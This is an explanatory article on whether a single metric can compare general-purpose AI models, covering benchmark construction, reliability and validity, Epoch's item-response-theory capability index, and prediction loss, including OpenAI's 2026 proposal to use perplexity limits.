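# Can one metric measure general-purpose AI models, or will competing metrics persist?

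## What a universal metric for AI models would be

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing, coding and answering scientific questions. People compare these models using hundreds of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A universal metric would be a single measure that most developers, users and regulators accept for comparing the models. None exists at the end of 2026. Several organisations publish candidates, which do not always rank the models in the same order.

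Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Fable first and Astra second. In its results, Fable also leads on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, while Astra leads on autonomous scientific research workflows, robotics (79 against 75) and building interactive 3D scenes (1,318 against 1,271).

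The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks the two models in the opposite order overall. Its *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives Astra 19.3% and Fable 16.4% on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in earning its top score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. The two testers thus disagree about which model is better, and their rankings may be of little use to a buyer with a small budget.

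### How a benchmark yields a score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into its parts, which are easiest to see in a multiple-choice exam. The task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, in this case from questions to letters. A dataset supplies the questions and the correct answers. A prompt template turns each question into the text the model receives, which may begin with a few solved examples. The tester fixes the operating conditions, which are the model version, the randomness of its output, the tools it can use and the amount of text it may generate. The criterion is the quality the tester cares about, here correctness. The metric is the calculation used as a proxy for the criterion, here the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

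Some tasks have no answer key. For 3D scenes, for example, Artificial Analysis relies on human graders. A common method for such tasks, popularized by the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, is to show people two outputs, ask which they prefer, and use the Elo formula from chess to compute a rating from many such choices.

The tester has a choice at each step, and different choices can give the same model different scores. Kan and colleagues publish two leaderboards from one benchmark. Fable and Astra both run behind safety classifiers, which block some requests about hacking or biology, and blocked tasks lower their scores on the main leaderboard. The alternative leaderboard drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and it gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one gives all or nothing. Kan and colleagues think one can argue that either leaderboard is the "correct" one.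 Refusals make a model less useful to a biologist, but it is strange to count them against its intelligence. An OpenAI model leads both leaderboards, so the choice does not change the winner here.

It can be unclear exactly what a test is rating. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in two areas. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), a Chinese news report on Astra's release, OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points above Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Fable's figure leaves out nine tasks that a backup model completed. Whether to count them depends on whether the score is meant to rate the model or the product.

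### From single tests to indices

For most of the 2010s, researchers built each AI system for one job, such as translation or labelling images, and tested it on a benchmark for that job. MMLU, released in 2020, combined multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects into a single exam. By the time of GPT-4o in 2024, it was one of the scores that companies commonly cited when they released a model, according to *How Do You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM. BIG-bench and HELM, both from 2022, tested a wider range of abilities. HELM also reported qualities such as robustness and fairness alongside accuracy, so each model received a set of scores instead of one. In 2023, Chatbot Arena added the votes of ordinary users. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for only one to three years. Today's composite indices, which combine a model's scores on several benchmarks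 into one number, are partly a response to that short lifespan. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks.

### Three senses of "universal metric"

A "universal metric" can mean one real quantity that all tests reflect, one scale to which all scores can be converted, or one measure that everyone agrees to use. The first is a claim about models, the second about scores, and the third about people, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

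A universal metric that measured one real quantity would measure a latent ability, which nobody observes directly and researchers infer from patterns in test scores. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) call belief in such an ability "realism". In their formulation, each model $M$ has a hidden representation $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers, and each task $t$ has a function $g_t$ that turns those numbers into a score, $g_t(I(M))$. They reject realism with a thought experiment about engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails, because the sports require incompatible designs.

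The robot example supports a weaker conclusion than Dhar and colleagues draw from it. Their definition of realism doesn't limit $k$, the number of hidden numbers, so realism is true but almost trivial when there are three sports and one hidden number for each. It becomes a substantive claim when $k$ is much smaller than the number of tasks, and a universal metric in this sense requires $k = 1$. Whether one number comes close to accounting for the scores of real models is an empirical question.

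Their own preference is for what they call generality, the average of a model's performance over a whole environment of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ gives each task its weight. This definition needs no hidden quantity, but someone has to choose $Q$. Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis choose differently, since a benchmark without government and real estate has a different $Q$ from one that includes them. Dhar and colleagues also want the measure to include how success falls as tasks get harder, because an average alone is not enough. Two models with the same average may differ completely if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest.

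A common scale is a more modest goal, which requires a rule for converting between measures, as between inches and centimetres. Epoch AI derives such a rule for the ECI by comparing the difficulty of benchmarks on which the same models have been tested. Models placed on a common scale can still show large differences in particular skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores for an earlier pair of models of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable led by 167 to 164.

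One agreed measure is a social fact. It holds when people quote the same number, whatever their reasons.

Any of the three can hold without the other two. A single ability could determine every result even if two laboratories each tested only their own models on their own secret exams. With no model or exam in common, nobody could convert one laboratory's scores into the other's, and the laboratories would have agreed on nothing. A scale can also exist alone. An athletics coach could draw up a private table that converts 1,500-metre times and shot put distances into points, although the two events suit very different bodies and no other coach uses the table. MMLU at its most popular came close to agreement alone. Developers routinely cited it, but it offered no way to convert scores from other tests, and its popularity was not evidence that a single ability lay behind its 57 subjects.

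### Reliability, validity and types of scale

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that the 3D test has 55 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204 on it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,202. Their order could easily reverse in a second run. Astra's lead of 2.9 percentage points on GDPx may be unreliable too, since it amounts to about six tasks if all 206 count equally.

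Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. ROUGE, a metric for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. It is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same score for the same text. But on XSum, a popular dataset, it measures the wrong thing. Some of the reference summaries are unfaithful to the articles they summarise, so ROUGE rewards models for unfaithful summaries, as the computer scientist Kathy McKeown told Communications of the ACM.

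The same test applies to composite indices. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This result counts against reading the index as a measure of fitness for a job, though it does not make the index wrong.

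A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so later models can improve on it by at most two percentage points. GDPx was far from saturated on its release day, when the best model scored 12%.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test, labelled June–August 2026, to check whether the model would still perform well.

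A last group of terms concerns what one may do with a number once one has it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual division in 1946. An ordinal scale gives order and nothing else: Fable is first on the Artificial Analysis index and Astra second, and the ranks alone do not reveal how far apart they are. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Elo ratings are built to work this way. In the usual chess version, a lead of $d$ points gives an expected share of wins of

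$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a 47-point lead like Astra's on 3D scenes means winning about 57% of comparisons, whether the two ratings are near 1,300 or near 800. The zero is arbitrary, however, and to call a rating of 1,318 "4% better" than 1,271 would be meaningless. A ratio scale has a true zero. Working time is the obvious case, since 45 minutes really is three times 15.

Percentages of correct answers are the most problematic scores here. As a count of tasks, a percentage has a true zero, and one model can solve twice as many tasks as another. As a measure of ability, it may be only ordinal. A four-point gain near the bottom of GDPx is numerically equal to a four-point gain near the top of FrontierMath, but the percentages don't show whether the two are equal improvements in ability. The claim that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, and the claim that one model is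 twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

### The two stages of training

Developers make these models in two main stages, and the candidates for a universal metric attach to different ones.

In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, to reduce this penalty. The average penalty on text the model has not seen is its prediction loss, also called pretraining loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A loss of 3 bits per token is equivalent to guessing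 among eight equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run it and check the result. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on both stages.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Prediction loss from pretraining would not measure that gain, whereas a benchmark score reflects both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and can pick ones that resemble well-known benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT and give it as one reason benchmark scores overstate real usefulness.

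### Four positions

Supporters of a composite index look for the best way to merge existing scores. Their strongest claim is that such an index can provide a common scale, and the ECI is the leading attempt to build one.

A 2026 proposal would compare all models by prediction loss instead of benchmark scores, on the grounds that predicting text well draws on nearly everything a model has learned.

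Others want units based on human work. One is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Another is the share of real paid jobs that a model can do to a professional standard. Hours and wages have a true zero, and people outside the field already understand them.

The remaining position is that competing metrics will persist, because a hospital, a software firm and a regulator want different things from the same model. Its defenders also doubt that any given score reliably measures even the one thing it is named for.

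## One scale built from many benchmarks

A benchmark can separate models only if they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to show why no single test can track progress for long. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is far more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Because developers keep moving to newer tests, two models released a few years apart may have no benchmark in common.

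Their remedy is to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another, then place every model and test on one scale. This takes little effort because it needs only existing scores. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it with Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI builds on the paper but belongs to Epoch alone.

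### A formula for test scores

The approach comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that places test-takers and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty. Educational testers use it to compare students who sat different exams. Here the AI models are the students, and each benchmark counts as a single exam question that a model can get partly right. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

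$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a score between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped, close to 0 when capability is far below difficulty, close to 1 when it is far above, and nearly straight in between. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores rise around that point.

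Suppose a model takes two tests, both with a slope of 1, and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, the model's capability is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's. If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0, the model's capability is 1 and the hard test's difficulty is 2.

Suppose two models have no test in common. One took only the easy test and scored 88%. Since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, its capability is 2. The other took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is also 2. On this scale the two models are equally capable. Swapping the tests would check this. The model that scored 88% on the easy test should score about 50% on the hard one.

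Unequal slopes make this harder. If the hard test had a slope of 2, a score of 27% would put a model only half a unit below the test's difficulty. One model that took both tests isn't enough to determine the slope, so the method needs several.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML (slope 0.08). ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

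### Fitting it to a table full of holes

The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which makes 6,802 possible scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of them, about one in five. From these they estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from growing without limit, which could otherwise happen with a model that scored 100% on everything. The fit takes a few seconds. It uses no release dates and no data on training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training a model), so the method does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

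In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. These definitions seem circular, but chess ratings have the same structure and work as long as enough of the players have played each other. The equivalent of a chess game here is a model taking several of the tests, so Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

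The formula fits the scores fairly well. The average $R^2$ (the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for) is 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. These are the same scores used to fit the formula, so predicting new ones would be a harder test. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

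By November 2026, Epoch had replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best guess. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cites better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of models as the benefits. Epoch publishes the mean of the range as the ECI, with a 90% interval. Bogaart and colleagues can now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

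The new procedure cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch trims them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice influences the results. The objection is plausible because, on the logistic curve for a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%. A model's other scores should lower such an estimate, and Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

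### Choosing a zero and a unit

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only through their difference, $C_m - D_b$, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would not change any either. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit, as Celsius did for temperature.

Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 ECI points. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch says it may revisit these anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

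An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals. The scale also has no maximum.

Ho and colleagues gave the number a more concrete meaning by matching it to the time horizon, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so agreement between the two measures is now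 weaker evidence than it was.

### Why the scale outlives its tests

A saturated test is still useful for building the scale. WinoGrande can no longer separate new models, but it helps to place those from 2023. Some of those models also have scores on harder tests, and later models have scores on those tests and on even harder ones. Because of these overlaps, GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 can have comparable scores even if no single test suits both.

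However, the scale constantly needs new, harder benchmarks at the top. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, gives a toy calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4 in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The logistic curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times the error in the capability estimate. The post describes its curves as very simplified, but the flattening follows from the logistic formula itself. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on that benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

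Very new tests have the opposite problem. When almost every model scores near zero, the data fall on the flat bottom of the S, and the fit can't precisely estimate how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and its estimates for them have much wider margins of error.

### What goes into the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI, up from 41 in Epoch's older description, with published scores for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from external leaderboards. The other 14, most of them older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, use scores that developers reported for their own models.

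Developers can choose to report only their favorable results. Epoch AI acknowledges this, but argues that its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the effect because their results are published whatever the outcome. The index omits benchmarks scored by Elo rating, such as the human votes on 3D scenes, because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1 and cannot use Elo ratings directly.

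Epoch rescales some scores before fitting. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch sets that level to zero, and a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. It also corrects for faulty questions. Epoch found errors in 43% of the questions in the original version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, which left 57% as the best possible score, so a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50%.

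One model can have many scores on one benchmark, because testers run it at different levels of thinking effort or through different providers. Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so successive versions of GPT-4o have separate entries. A model's ECI may therefore combine a coding score from one setting with a mathematics score from another, and a buyer who uses a single, cheaper setting may get less capability than the ECI indicates. The index does not include price or speed.

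Epoch also publishes versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope and re-estimate only the model's capability, using the benchmarks for that field. GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 in Lee's comparison and a mathematics score of 170, which means it did as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 170. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 for the cybersecurity version.

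### What the scale has been used to find

Every model in this table held the record when it came out. The last score comes from Bogaart and colleagues, and the rest come from a slightly earlier Epoch AI dataset.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
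| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Hong places GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so all these scores can change. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from an initial 166 to 169 by November, a shift larger than the original gap between it and its nearest rival.

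A common scale lets researchers measure how long a model keeps its lead. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led for about a year, and that no model since has led for even a third as long.

The more important use is to measure the pace of progress. A run of saturated tests can look like a sudden acceleration when the tests were just easy or steep, and the fit is meant to separate those explanations. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the record-holding models and found that the best breakpoint was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 a year afterward, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI reports a similar acceleration of 90% from the index and connects it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to more reinforcement learning.

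The timing and the detection method both weaken this finding. The break came about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so it only roughly fits the proposed cause. The method also produces many false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The estimated speedup of 1.95 times is also just short of the doubling they required for a detection. METR's time horizons offer some support because they also sped up in 2024, but Epoch dates that change to October and estimates it at only 40%.

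Epoch AI reports that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's score of 150, the record would reach about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about five months ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's own contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score is a single data point.

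Ho and colleagues also used the scale to separate two sources of progress, more computation and better algorithms. They assume that

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is the model's training compute, $k$ is the capability that extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate $k$, they needed models that differ in compute and share a training recipe. Meta's LLaMA models come in families of this kind, and three families give an average $k$ of 0.168. Among record-holding models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

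$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate of six is fragile because it depends on twelve LLaMA models and varies widely between families. The original LLaMA implies a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues doubt the last figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check.

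### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, in its risk assessments to track how fast its models are improving. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added private benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The links between the internal and public data are sparse, as if hardly any models in the two-test example had taken both tests, so nobody can directly compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's.

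The AECI shows that a method can spread without producing a shared number, though this may not matter much for Anthropic's purpose. To tell whether its own progress is speeding up, a company needs a scale that stays consistent over time, not one that matches anyone else's. Private benchmarks also let it add harder tests as soon as the old ones saturate, and rival developers can't train on them. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the tests.

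### Limits the authors concede

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They used one to see whether the simplest version would give informative results, and they suggest versions with several dimensions as future work. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including inconsistencies in how testers run them. The tests are often unrealistic and cover only part of economically useful work, and the paper's selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the gap in capability between open and closed models is larger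 than the gap in their ECI scores. Adding similar benchmarks won't remove a bias they all share.

A subtler problem is that the scale treats each benchmark as one item. Item response theory normally uses the result on every question, but many benchmarks publish only an average, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the fit as a single score. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues want to collect question-level results in future. For now, users can choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to those they trust, provided that enough models have taken them. That flexibility is useful to a hospital or a software firm, but users who choose or weight benchmarks differently will no longer have the same scale.

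## Prediction loss as the common measure

Prediction loss removes the need to choose benchmarks. A tester needs only text the model has not seen and the probability the model gave to each token. The tester still has to choose the text, but doesn't have to write questions or decide how much each one counts.

### The formula

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. With natural logarithms in place of base 2, the average penalty over a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, or cross-entropy loss, is

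$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2. Its loss $L$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Its perplexity, $e^L$, is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity always increases with loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

Two models can have the same average loss but predict individual tokens differently. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.693, and so does a model that gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 1/4. Much of any text is easy to predict, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, so a large gain on a few difficult tokens may barely change the average.

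### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in less space. One method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the last interval has a width of 1/16. Picking out an interval that small takes about 4 bits, the sum of the three penalties (1 + 2 + 1). Anyone with the same model can use those bits to repeat the divisions and recover the text.

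Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. A program that stores one continuation in 3 bits and another in 5 in effect assigns them probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor.

The argument for treating compression as a sign of intelligence is that predicting some text requires working something out. If a document sets out a new calculation and then gives the answer, a model can predict the answer reliably only by doing the calculation. There is also some direct evidence from 31 public models from different organisations, whose average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics rise almost linearly with how well they compress text.

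### An ancestor that nobody can compute

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure meant to apply to any intelligent machine. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The formula resembles Dhar and colleagues' generality, except that the weights are set by program length instead of by a tester.

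The connection between Legg and Hutter's formula and prediction goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal predictor. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight, as the formula does. Predicting well then means finding short descriptions of the data. Legg and Hutter's agent also has to act.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some of the shorter programs will keep running with no sign of stopping. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether such a program will ever finish.

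The measure also depends on the language in which programs are written, or more formally on the reference machine that runs them, because this choice affects program length. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but weight falls exponentially with $K$. If chess needs 20 more bits on one machine than on another, its weight is about a million times smaller on the first. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

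Prediction loss is easy to compute, but choosing the text to measure it on raises a milder form of the same problem. A company that tests its models on code gives most weight to whatever helps predict code.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on November 22, 2026 that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI's many techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in that process. A measure of that progress should therefore remain informative even when AI does much of the research.

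He supported the proposal with OpenAI's own figures, which competitors can also use. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019. It tests models from GPT-3.5 onward on internal code that it keeps out of training, which should prevent contamination. The published data cover 13 models, all measured at the end of pretraining.

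overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, although he doesn't know what they will be. The worked example above falls inside that window: at 0.693, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is 50%. For GPT-3.5 it was 37%.

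Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute, which some laws use as a threshold, because it can reflect algorithmic improvements that make a model more capable without more compute. Tenobrus of METR makes this argument in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

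Pachocki's essay also names four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Figures from different companies are hard to compare, loss values are detached from evaluations that people can act on, loss does not account for advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

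Prediction loss is detached from practical evaluations, which limits what anyone can learn from a loss threshold. Pachocki could connect a loss of 0.76 with mathematics only after a model had reached it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The unknown floor makes it hard to interpret even a precise change in loss. A model's expected loss has two parts,

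$$L = H + D$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the text and $D$ is the extra penalty for giving the wrong probabilities. Only $D$ can shrink. If $H$ were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss. If $H$ were 0.3, the same fall would remove 15%. Equal differences in loss mean equal savings in bits, so loss is an interval scale for compression, but that doesn't make it one for ability.

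### The steep fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data for METR and fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each multiplication of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. At the new rate, loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

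Fits of this kind can show false breaks, as Ho and colleagues found when they tested theirs on artificial data. But a sevenfold change is much larger than the near-doubling they estimated, and harder to dismiss as noise.

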